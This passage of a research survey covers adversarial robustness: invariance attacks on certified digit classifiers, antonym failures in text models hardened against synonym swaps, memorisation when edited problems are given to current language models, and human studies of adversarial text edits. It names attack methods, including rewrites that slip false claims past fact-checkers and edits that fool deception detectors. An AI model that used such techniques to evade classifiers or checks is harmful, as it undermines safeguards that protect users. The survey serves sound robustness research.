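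Their more realistic example is a digit classifier that first turns each pixel white if its brightness is above one half and black otherwise. Most changes of less than half the brightness range therefore don't affect the network's output. But people can see grey strokes that this step erases, so an image can change from a 1 to a 4 for a human reader while the network receives the same input.

### The evidence from handwritten digits

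Tramèr and colleagues ran their main experiment on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image task on which researchers had achieved strong robustness. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a radius of 0.4 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.4 at once.

Their automated attack starts from a test image and searches the training data for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moves the test image's pixels towards that target as far as the radius permits. They made 100 images this way, and one of them also altered 50 test images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people classified the altered images, mixed with unmodified digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the participants agreed on a new digit. At a radius of 0.4, 37% of the automated attacks and 88% of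 the hand-made ones succeeded.

They then ran these images through a network certified at the same radius on 87% of the MNIST test set. On the automated images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as a certified network should, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63% (the paper's introduction says 60%). On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would.

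The automated figure covers all 100 images, including those that people still read as the original digit. A network that never changed its answer would agree with people on roughly 63% of the automated images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The two results therefore differ mainly because the hand-made attacks flipped more labels, and the network missed nearly all the flips in both sets.

Undefended networks did better on the images whose label had flipped. At a radius of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the successful automated images. Binary-ABS, a network with a published accuracy of 60% under conventional attacks at that radius, agreed on 8%. These percentages come from only 37 images. In the 2019 experiment, the undefended network missed every successful image at a radius of 0.3, so the advantage of leaving a network undefended may depend on the network.

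A further experiment gives better evidence that robust training causes the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks for increasingly large radii, and agreement with people on the flipped images fell as the radius grew. A network trained for a radius of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one even on flipped images at 0.3 and above, which lie outside the region used in training.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) later corrected one part of the method. They wanted to train networks on label-flipping digits, which required a correct label for each one, but they found that the automated attack's labels were unreliable. This is not surprising, since most of the automated images in the 2020 study had failed to change what people saw. Training on 500 such images with the algorithm's labels cut a network's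 accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. With labels chosen by ten people, accuracy fell only to 95.0%.

The correction doesn't change the earlier agreement figures, because Tramèr and colleagues scored the networks against human labels. Rauter and colleagues also reproduced the trade-off on the hand-made images, as the top two rows of their results show.

| Training | Accuracy under sensitivity-based attack | Agreement with people on hand-made images |
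|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Against sensitivity-based attacks | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against both kinds of attack at once | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training against both kinds of attack gave a useful compromise, but it didn't match the better network in either column. All the evidence comes from one simple image task, and only tests with antonyms and similar edits can show whether language models fail in the same way.

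### Why an overly robust model can still score well

The certified network ignores real changes of digit but still did well on the test set, partly because MNIST images are almost entirely black and white. If a pixel is 0 in one image and 1 in another, changes of up to 0.4 can only bring it to 0.4 and 0.6, so the two perturbation sets share no image and both originals can have certificates. At a radius of 0.5, every black-and-white image could become the same uniform grey, and no model could be certified on two different digits. Below that radius, the overlap argument places no ceiling on the test score. The region around a single image may still contain other digits, but the test set doesn't include those in-between images.

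The network also needs something in the data that predicts the label and survives large changes. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature, and they show how one arises with an artificial task. In a simplified version, every input has a label of +1 or −1 and two features:

- Feature A is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the correct label.
- Feature B is +1 or −1, and in the world at large it matches the label 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

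People who assemble datasets leave out odd cases. Suppose that, as a result, B matches the label about 95% of the time in a dataset. Changes of up to 0.99 can't reverse the sign of B, so a classifier that uses only B keeps its 95% accuracy on the dataset under every such change. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 reverses the sign of A, which also reverses the correct label. An adversary who can make changes of that size can therefore always find one that leaves the classifier wrong.

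MNIST has real features of this sort. The number of pixels brighter than one half should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and changes of 0.4 hardly affect it. A text classifier could rely on a film's genre in a similar way. If a dataset's reviews of documentaries happened to be mostly favourable, the word "documentary" would predict a positive label, and changing adjectives would not remove it. A classifier that relied on the word could be certified against adjective swaps and still label a documentary's worst review positive. Testing would not reveal the problem if the test reviews had the same bias.

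One remedy is to vary the unreliable feature during training, so that it stops predicting the label. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the digits. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

### Safe against any replacement

For some texts, researchers have proved that replacing any single word cannot change the classifier's answer, whether the new word is a synonym, an antonym or nonsense. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) measure how far a word's vector can move before the answer changes. Finding the exact distance takes too much computation, so they calculate a lower bound. If that bound is greater than the distance between any two points in the space of word vectors, no replacement for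 that word can change the answer.

They obtained this result for some IMDB reviews, cut to at most 100 words, using convolutional networks with very small word vectors. These vectors were trained only on the classification task and captured a word's emotional polarity but not its full meaning. The result doesn't extend far beyond such networks. On the short review sentences of SST, the average guaranteed distance was 27.8% of the space's width when the vectors had five dimensions, but 0.2% when they had 100.

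The word-score model shows why this kind of safety can be right or wrong. Suppose each word scores between −0.5 and 0.7, so replacing one lowers the total by at most 1.2. A long review with a total of 5 stays positive after any four replacements, because 5 − 4.8 = 0.2. "This is a good film" stays positive after any replacement of "good", because its total can't fall below 0.3. The arithmetic is the same, but a reviewer who has praised a film for a whole page still likes it if one adjective changes, while the verdict of the five-word review depends entirely on "good".

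Long texts tend to be safer in practice. La Malfa and colleagues searched for single-word replacements that changed a network's answer, using 50-dimensional vectors. They succeeded on 39.7% of IMDB reviews and 81.1% of SST sentences. Per word, the success rates were 5.1% and 37.4%. They attribute the difference to how many words contribute to the decision, which is many in a long review and perhaps only one or two in a short sentence.

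Even in a long review, one word can decide the verdict. A reviewer may spend 200 words describing the plot and then write "I would never watch it again", where changing "never" to "gladly" reverses the verdict. If a classifier's prediction provably stays the same under any replacement in that review, it can't be based on the sentence that contains the verdict. It may be based on the plot summary instead, in which case the certificate indicates a problem with the classifier.

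Changing a word's polarity doesn't always change the correct label either. In the SST sentence "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre", La Malfa and colleagues replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently". The network switched from negative to positive, but the new sentence still calls its subject mediocre, so this was an ordinary sensitivity error. In a positive IMDB review, replacing "many" with "worst" also switched the network's answer to negative. Whether that switch was an error depends on the rest of the review.

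People can settle such cases, as they did for the hand-made digits. Researchers could give readers a certified review and ask them to reverse its verdict by replacing one word. Whenever a reader succeeds, the certificate proves that the model gets the new review wrong.

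## Do text models hardened against synonym swaps miss changes that flip the label?

Robust training could make a model miss label changes in two ways. First, a faulty synonym list adds a text with a different correct label to the perturbation set, and training teaches the model to give that text the original's label.

The second way can occur even when the list of substitutes is correct. The earlier word-score model gives "bad" −1.2 and the rest of "This is a bad film" 0.8, so it correctly calls the review negative. Training on harmless substitutes for "good", such as "fine", might halve the score of every adjective, because the model's output then changes less when an adjective is swapped. "This is a bad film" would then total 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the model would call it positive, although "bad" was never on the list.

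No certificate guarantees this second kind of error, so only an experiment can show whether it happens.

### The experiment with synonyms and antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, ran such an experiment on BERT and RoBERTa. They chose tasks about pairs of sentences because reversing the meaning of one word is likely to change how the sentences relate. In MNLI, the model predicts whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). In QQP, it predicts whether two questions from Quora are duplicates.

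They hardened the models with the training procedure from SAFER, the smoothing method of Ye and colleagues. At each step, it swaps random words for listed synonyms and keeps the original label. After training, they attacked each model in two ways, starting from pairs that it had classified correctly:

- The synonym attack could replace any number of words with close neighbours. It succeeded if the model's answer changed.
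- The antonym attack could replace one word with an antonym from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It succeeded if the model's answer stayed the same.

Both attacks began with the words that most influenced the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, before and after hardening. It includes two further datasets, MRPC (paraphrases) and SNLI (entailment), on which only BERT was tested.

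| Model and dataset | Synonym failures, ordinary → SAFER | Antonym failures, ordinary → SAFER |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 36.6 → 10.6 | 57.5 → 63.3 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 30.9 → 10.0 | 55.9 → 67.2 |
| BERT, QQP | 21.2 → 4.8 | 44.9 → 50.1 |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 18.9 → 4.9 | 40.5 → 46.1 |
| BERT, MRPC | 8.2 → 3.2 | 67.8 → 77.2 |
| BERT, SNLI | 27.5 → 4.2 | 69.9 → 72.1 |

Antonym failures rose in all six rows, by 2 to 11 points. This rise was hard to detect from ordinary accuracy. BERT's accuracy on MNLI, for example, fell only from 84.0% to 83.8%. Training in smaller batches further reduced synonym failures and increased antonym failures, which suggests that the same change in the model causes both.

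These increases are small compared with the failure rates before hardening, though. BERT failed on 57.5% of the MNLI antonym attacks without any hardening, so most of its antonym failures must have another cause.

A different hardening method, A2T, didn't show the same pattern. It trains the model on synonym swaps that an attack has found, instead of random ones. On MNLI, antonym failures fell by about one point for BERT and rose by about one point for RoBERTa. On QQP, they rose from 40.5% to 42.4% for RoBERTa but fell from 44.9% to 36.3% for BERT. A2T also protected less against synonym swaps than SAFER did, leaving BERT with 21.7% failures on MNLI. Perhaps antonym failures rise only when hardening is strong, or only with SAFER's random swaps. Chen and colleagues say both methods leave models more vulnerable to antonyms, but their figures show a consistent increase over ordinary training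 only for SAFER.

### Did the antonyms flip the label?

Chen and colleagues assumed that swapping in an antonym changes the correct label and reported no human labels for the edited pairs, but they chose cases where the assumption was plausible. They left neutral MNLI pairs out of the antonym attack because the swap may leave such a pair neutral. On QQP, they attacked only duplicates because an antonym is unlikely to make two different questions duplicates.

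They also give an example where the assumption fails. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" entails "we should have some outdoor activities". Changing "great" to "bad" makes the first sentence odd, but the entailment still holds because it depends on "we should go out and have fun".

The attack makes this problem worse because it searches for swaps that leave the model's answer unchanged. Suppose a pair of sentences allows five antonym swaps, four of which flip the label. A perfect model would change its answer for those four and keep it for the fifth, and an attack that tried all five would count the fifth as a success. The failure rates in the table are therefore probably too high. Some of the increase under SAFER could even be an improvement, if the hardened models were better at ignoring antonyms that don't change the label. Human labels for the successful attacks would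 show how much of the increase comes from real failures, as they did for the altered digits.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues describe a test that is less open to this objection. They added or removed a verb's negation, for instance changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". As SAFER training went on, failures on these edits rose on QQP, but there was no significant trade-off on MNLI. RoBERTa's antonym failures had risen most on MNLI, so the result there may depend a good deal on the choice of edit.

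The results are also limited to sentence-pair tasks. Chen and colleagues tried toxicity detection, adding or removing toxic words, but dropped it from the results because adding toxic words already succeeded almost every time. Hardening could hardly have raised that success rate, so the omission doesn't hide a counterexample. They didn't test sentiment, the task that most work on certification uses.

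The experiment also doesn't fully separate the two ways in which training can do harm. The synonym lists came from GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from which words appear near each other, and opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts. Jia and colleagues used vectors adjusted to push antonyms apart, but Chen and colleagues mention no such adjustment. If some opposites got onto the lists, SAFER was directly training the models to ignore swaps between them. In a summary of their work, Chen and colleagues give imperfect synonyms as a reason to expect a trade-off.

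The remaining finding is narrower than the paper's conclusion. SAFER training made two older models keep their answers more often when one word in a sentence pair was replaced with its opposite. Some of those unchanged answers were surely mistakes, but nobody has counted them, and we can't tell how many of the mistakes came from faulty synonym lists.

More recent work also finds that hardening a model against one kind of edit can affect how it handles others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score texts, including rerankers, which put search results in order. Stronger training against word swaps made the models more resistant to swaps, but it often did little for their resistance to inserted text and sometimes reduced it. The experiment didn't test whether the models missed edits that change the correct label.

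### Training on both kinds of edit

Chen and colleagues propose Balanced Adversarial Training, which uses antonyms as well as synonyms. For each training text x, it makes a synonym version x_s and an antonym version x_a. The network represents each text internally as a row of numbers, from which the final layer computes the answer. Training with a contrastive loss pulls the representation of x_s towards that of x and pushes the representation of x_a away. This is meant to correct the mismatch between distance and label that Tramèr and colleagues described in images.

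Let d be the distance between two representations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairwise version of the method minimises

L = L_task + α · d(x, x_s) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_a)),

where L_task is the ordinary training loss and α and β are weights. The last term penalises the network whenever the antonym version is closer to the original than a margin m. The triplet version instead compares the two distances with each other:

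L = L_task + λ · max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)).

Suppose the synonym version is at distance 0.2 and the antonym version at 0.3, with a margin of 1 and all weights set to 1. The pairwise penalty is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, and moving the antonym version out to 0.8 would lower it to 0.4. The triplet penalty is the same in both cases. Because no distance exceeds 1, the two penalties differ only in their weights at this margin, which Chen and colleagues found to work best.

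The next table compares the triplet version with the other kinds of training, again as percentages of successful attacks.

| Training | BERT on MNLI: synonym failures | BERT on MNLI: antonym failures | RoBERTa on QQP: synonym failures | RoBERTa on QQP: antonym failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 18.9 | 40.5 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.9 | 46.1 |
| Balanced (triplet) | 25.7 | 34.3 | 16.9 | 13.0 |

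Balanced training resisted both kinds of attack better than ordinary training and kept accuracy on unedited text about the same. But it protected against synonym swaps less than SAFER did, losing more than half of SAFER's improvement for BERT on MNLI and most of it for RoBERTa on QQP.

The gains on antonyms are hard to interpret, because training and testing both used antonyms from WordNet without a check on whether the label had flipped. A model that changed its answer whenever a word was swapped for its antonym would have no antonym failures, but it would get the example about the weather wrong. The results show that balanced training makes models respond more to antonyms, but not whether the new answers are right.

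### Reversed words in programming problems

Today's language models are far more capable than BERT, but some of them have also kept an old answer when a word changed. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave 50 programming problems from LeetCode to six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one part of the study, they changed a single pivotal word, such as "max" to "min", and then repeated this up to ten times, keeping the earlier changes.

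Ismailov and Asanova ran each program that a model wrote on the tests for the unedited problem. If the program passed, they concluded that the model had solved the old problem and ignored the edit. With the original function names in place, 46% of the programs passed the old tests. The other 54% failed, which they count as adapting to the change.

Nobody wrote new tests for the edited problems, so the share that the models solved is unknown. The 54% doesn't measure it. A program can fail the old tests because it is simply wrong, and the models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any editing.

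The 46% is also an uncertain measure of error. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the word changes, and Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some of the edited problems may have been compatible with the old tests, in which case passing would be correct. The figure also averages over different amounts of editing. For most of the non-reasoning models, fewer than 30% of programs still passed after ten changes.

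The function names could also contradict the edited text. If a problem asks for the smallest value but the function is still called "findMaximum", a programmer might reasonably take "smallest" for a mistake. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the names with a neutral word, the pass rate on the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. Models sold for their reasoning did no better than the others at noticing changed words, as the 1.6-point difference was not statistically significant.

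### Memory as a rival explanation

LeetCode problems and their solutions are widely available online, so a model may have memorised them in training. It could recognise a problem from a few familiar words and reproduce the memorised solution, even when one changed word makes that solution wrong. Robust training would not be the cause of this mistake.

Another part of the study supports this explanation. When Ismailov and Asanova deleted more and more of each problem's words but kept the function name, the models still passed the original tests about 85% of the time. The remaining text could hardly have specified the full task, so the models were probably relying on the function name and on what they had memorized.

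A model may give its old answer to a new question because it is excessively invariant or because it has memorised the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test for telling these apart. A model that recalls an answer should tend to keep it after a small edit that changes the question's meaning, but may lose it when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. An excessively invariant model should keep its answer in both cases. Ismailov and Asanova could have separated the two explanations better by including plain paraphrases of the problems.

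Riddles provide the clearest evidence that remembering a text can keep a model from noticing an edit. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which makes sense if Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals but only 50.7% on the altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, scoring 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the originals.

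To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. All the models ran without extended reasoning, so the results may understate what they can do. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the rest, with the smallest drop in performance between the two versions.

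The same thing happens with famous probability puzzles. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a variant in which switching is the wrong choice, and several models still recommended it.

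Models don't always repeat a memorised answer when the problem changes, however. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed mathematics problems by giving the original answer and asking for one of the numbers in the question. Some models did repeat the original answer, but DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 96.5% on the reversed versions of GSM8K's school problems, against 96.6% on the originals. On AgentCoMa, which mixes arithmetic with common sense, its score fell from 75.0% to 60.5%.

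### Negation and changed names in current models

Tests from the second half of 2026 show large improvements and some surprising failures, including which small edits current models still miss. They don't compare the same model before and after hardening against synonym swaps, so they can't show whether hardening causes the failures.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any city except Madrid answers correctly. On questions the models had first answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer only 48.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 60.3%. Six open models ranged from 28.9% to 62.6%.

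Memorised facts can't be the whole explanation. For one set of questions, Yoon and colleagues invented people and supplied documents describing their families. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on these questions, changing its answer in 39.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for real-world facts. Claude Sonnet 5 did about equally well on both, at 67.0% and 66.3%.

The models may fail partly because the questions are strange. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a reader might take the "not" for a typing error. Human annotators checked the questions and the grading, but Yoon and colleagues didn't report how often people would give the original answer themselves, so the failure rates are hard to judge.

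Yoon and colleagues also examined the internals of Gemma 3-12B, one of the open models. They found that the word "not" affected the model even when it failed to change its answer, but too weakly to outweigh the original answer. One attention head normally draws on the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". The head's attention to those words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model successfully changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated itself.

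They then trained the model to shift its preferences further when it was more confident in the original answer. They trained on only one of their six question sets, and on the other five the share of changed answers rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, with almost no loss of general ability. A standard method, direct preference optimisation, raised it to 99.2%, but only about half of the new answers were the right kind of thing, such as a city. As with balanced training, the model changed its answer more readily than it found a sensible new one.

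Claude Sonnet 5 does not have this problem when a prompt spells out how to interpret "not". *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could decide if a statement followed from a set of logical rules. The right answer could depend on the reading of "not", for example on whether failing to prove a claim counts as showing that it is false. The researchers kept the rules the same and changed the reading that the prompt specified. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly under all four readings. Three smaller open models scored between 31% and 74% across the readings.

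The wording of a negation still matters for some models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a negation was a prefix or the word "not", even though the content was the same. It also cites Elkins and Chun's audit of models' ethical decisions, in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under a simple negation.

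Changing names gives a more encouraging result. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia passages on famous topics with invented ones. When this changed the correct answer to a reasoning question, all nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse than on the original passages. But their wrong answers were rarely the old, factual ones, so they had usually noticed that the facts were different. These edits were much easier to notice than a single "not", since they changed dozens of details in each passage.

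Newer models are also getting better at detecting changes that make a problem impossible. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) paired valid engineering problems with flawed versions, some of which involved a physical state that couldn't exist, such as a structure carrying a load beyond its point of collapse. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was better than Claude Sonnet 5 at rejecting the flawed versions for all five types of flaw. On the 24 pairs both models answered, it led 19 to 0.

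## How often do the edits used in practice keep the label, and how often the meaning?

Researchers have asked people two questions about edited texts. In a label study, readers see the edited text and answer the task's question, such as whether a review is positive. In a meaning study, they also see the original and judge whether the edit changed its meaning. Most of these studies use edits made by attacks on classifiers.

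### Studies that ask for the label

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) compared nine attacks that alter words. Each of the 378 participants read five edited and five unedited reviews of films or businesses, in mixed order, and labeled each positive or negative. No review was longer than 50 words. Readers gave the edited reviews their original label 71.86% of the time, compared with 88.78% for the unedited ones.

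Readers gave the original label to 87.5% of the reviews edited by an attack called IGA, but to only 55.4% of those edited by BAE or CLARE, which is little better than guessing. BAE and CLARE use a language model to find replacement words that fit the surrounding sentence. These replacements can reverse the meaning, since "awful" fits most sentences that contain "good".

FGA, the genetic search that Jia and colleagues used to test their networks, is the attack closest to the certified sets described earlier. It draws on the same kind of neighbour lists. Readers gave the original label to 84.2% of the reviews it edited, and the difference from the rate for unedited reviews was not statistically significant.

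In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) collected 1.5 million edited texts that had fooled a classifier and had people rate 5,581 of them. Five workers scored the sentiment or toxicity of each edited text from 1 to 5 without seeing the original, and the median score decided the label. Overall, 67.6% of the rated texts kept their label. The figure was about 81% on each of three toxic-comment datasets, but only 48% to 52% on three sentiment datasets.

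The sentiment figures are low partly because of the scoring. A positive or negative text counted as losing its label if its median rating was exactly 3, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues made readers choose positive or negative. Toxicity may also be harder to remove by accident, because a comment with several insults stays toxic when an edit spoils one of them.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report a much lower figure in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of edited texts for five language tasks. At least four out of five annotators agreed on the original label for only around 10% of the edited texts. But most of the other 90% never reached an annotator, because automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of all the texts, either because an edit failed to fool two further models or because it changed too many words.

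Of the texts that people read, 30% to 40% failed because too few annotators agreed, and 20% to 30% failed because the majority chose a new label, so roughly 30% to 50% passed. Requiring four votes out of five is sensible for a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but a text can fail this rule even if its label hasn't changed.

### Readers also miss the label of unedited texts

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants would put 28.14% of the edited texts in a different class from the original. This figure overstates how many labels the edits flipped, because the same participants disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11.22% of the unedited texts.

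A simple model can correct for this. Suppose that readers miss the true label equally often on edited and unedited texts, and that a share q of the edits flip the label. A reader who sees a flipped text gives it the old label only by mistake, so

0.8878(1 − q) + 0.1122q = 0.7186,

which makes q about 22%. For FGA, the same calculation gives about 6%, and for BAE and CLARE about 43%.

An edit can also garble a review without reversing its meaning. If readers had to guess the labels of garbled reviews, half of their guesses would match the old label. Guessing alone would therefore explain the overall result only if 44% of the edited reviews were unreadable. The edits probably reversed some reviews and garbled others, since readers rated the clarity of the edited texts at 2.60 out of 4, against 3.44 for the originals. A forced choice between "positive" and "negative" can't separate the two kinds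 of damage, because readers can't mark a text as impossible to label.

### Studies that ask about meaning

Edits do considerably worse when people compare their meaning with the original's. Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, and both scored below the pass mark the researchers had set, 4 out of 5. TextFooler, which replaces words with close neighbours in a vector space, averaged 3.28, and the genetic attack that Jia and colleagues adapted averaged 2.70.

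Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the required similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average meaning ratings on three review datasets rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, but the attack's success rate fell from 85–93% to 5–14%, so most of its apparent successes had depended on looser edits.

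In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), workers saw two short fragments that differed in a single highlighted word and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 3% of BAE's scored above 5, which meant at least some agreement.

"BERT is Robust!" estimates that between 96% and 99% of attacks change the meaning. The estimate is based on ratings of single substitutions, since no one rated whole edited texts. If a share p of substitutions keep the meaning, and each substitution is independent of the others, a text with i substitutions keeps its meaning with probability p^i. For TextFooler, p is 24%, so the probability is 5.8% for two substitutions and 1.4% for three.

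Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that substitutions aren't independent, but they argue that the estimate, if anything, overstates how often attacks preserve meaning, since readers should be less willing to accept several changes than one. The estimate could also understate it if good substitutions cluster. For example, if 24% of texts contained only good substitutions and the rest only bad ones, 24% of the edited texts would keep their meaning however many words changed. The ratings of single words are therefore better evidence than the headline estimate.

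The pilot by Hauser and colleagues also showed how easily people misunderstand the question. Many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved a sentence's meaning, so the researchers had to add a note explaining that it wasn't enough for both words to fit the same context.

Some studies report much better results, but they used different edits or an easier question. For *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers judged whether edited instructions to language models meant the same as the originals, and they accepted at least 85%. For *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), people rated how well personal stories fitted a short summary of the events. The rewritten stories averaged 3.83 and 3.85, against 3.89 for the originals. A rewritten story can change many details and still fit the summary, so this is a weaker test than comparing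 the two stories directly.

### Both questions about the same edits

In a later part of their survey, Dyrmishi and colleagues showed participants an original review beside its edited version and asked whether the edit preserved the meaning. The options were "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) and "yes" (4), and the average answer was 2.11.

| Attack | Edited reviews given the original label (%) | Average meaning rating (1–4) |
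|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1 | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 1.7 |

No attack reached a meaning rating of "almost", not even the four whose label results were statistically indistinguishable from those of unedited text. The two measures mostly rise and fall together, but Kuleshov and PWWS have the same rating for meaning and differ by 12 points on the label. The participants answered the two questions about different reviews, so the table compares attacks, not individual edits.

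In *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022) measured how often the same edits kept the label and how often they kept the meaning. They took 100 successful edits of Yelp reviews from each of three attacks, including their own, PLAT, which replaces whole phrases. Volunteers saw each original beside the edited version, with the changes in bold. They judged that PLAT's edits preserved the sentiment, which is the label here, in 77.1% of cases but the meaning in only 39.8%. For CLARE, another of the three attacks, the figures were 49.8% and 33.3%.

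So at least 37% of PLAT's edits changed the meaning but not the sentiment. In one review, PLAT replaced "I love this place" with "I can't recommend Aptopia enough", and the classifier's prediction switched to negative. The new sentence changes the meaning by naming a business the original didn't mention, but the reviewer is still clearly pleased. This counts as a classifier error if edits only have to keep the label, but a test that requires the same meaning should exclude the edit.

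The sentiment question was also stricter than the label standard requires. Lei and colleagues asked whether any modification flipped the sentiment of the part it changed, not whether it changed the whole review's label. A long, enthusiastic review with one phrase turned negative would fail their test but still be positive overall. The share of edits that kept the review's label may therefore be higher than 77.1%.

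Despite this gap, researchers use one measure as evidence for the other. In *LBA* (2026), ten volunteers labeled the sentiment of 50 edited reviews per attack and dataset, and the paper cites their high accuracy as confirmation that its attack preserves the original meaning. But that accuracy is evidence only that the edits kept the label. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), four evaluators assigned labels and separately rated how well the edits preserved meaning.

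### Edits chosen because they fooled a model

Almost all these figures describe successful attacks, which are a biased sample of edits because they include cases where the classifier was right to change its answer.

Suppose a perturbation set contains 1,000 edited texts, and 50 of them have a new correct label. A good classifier rightly changes its answer on 45 of those 50 and wrongly changes it on 19 of the other 950. These 64 changes all count as successful attacks. A human study of the successes would find that only about 30% keep the original label, although 95% of the full set does. If the classifier improved and made only five mistakes on the 950 texts that keep their label, the study's figure would drop to 10%.

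In a human evaluation in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), judges found that only 7% of the edited texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all the edits (96%) targeted a model that had been hardened against attacks, so few edits that preserved the meaning may have been able to fool it. The paper attributes the result to how the attack chose words, which allowed antonyms, and to its tendency to delete words, and both explanations could be right.

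Selection matters less when the edits are good to begin with. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) used naturally occurring edits, such as copy editing, to the passages in a reading test. People could still find the correct answer in 86% of 210 edited passages that had led models to a wrong answer.

The rates from attack studies therefore can't be applied to a whole certified set, and they probably make typical edits look worse than they are. This is only partly reassuring, because even a small share of a very large set is many texts.

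*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is unusual because people checked its edits whether or not they had fooled a model. Two language models rewrote false claims to try to get them past an automatic fact-checker. Experts then judged whether 400 of the 4,000 rewrites still made the original false claim. The reported error rates imply that 180 of the 400, or 45%, did. The figure is low partly because one of the five rewriting strategies deliberately removed or weakened details. That strategy changed one fact-checker's verdict 78.4% of the time, but only one rewrite out of 375 (0.27%) both changed the verdict and kept the claim.

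Their test comes closer to requiring the same meaning than the same label. One false claim gave 2010 as the year of a film made in 2007. A rewrite changed the year to 2007, which made the claim true, so the fact-checker's new answer was correct. Changing the year to 2009 would leave the claim false and its label the same, but the rewrite would still fail the test because it makes a different claim.

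### Filters that try to keep the label

PLAT checks the label more directly than most attacks, which rely on similarity to the original. Lei and colleagues trained a language model to fill gaps in text from a stated class, such as positive reviews. For each candidate phrase, the model estimates how probable the phrase is in that position if the review is positive, and how probable it is if the review is negative. The filter computes

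R = probability under the original class ÷ highest probability under any other class

and discards the phrase if R is below 1.

Suppose the gap is in "The soup was ___" and the original review is positive. If "delicious" has a probability of 0.020 under the positive class and 0.004 under the negative class, R is 5 and the filter keeps the word. If "watery" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.010, R is 0.1 and the filter discards it. (These numbers are invented.) The filter doesn't require the new phrase to have the same meaning as the old one, which helps to explain how PLAT could preserve sentiment so much more often than meaning.

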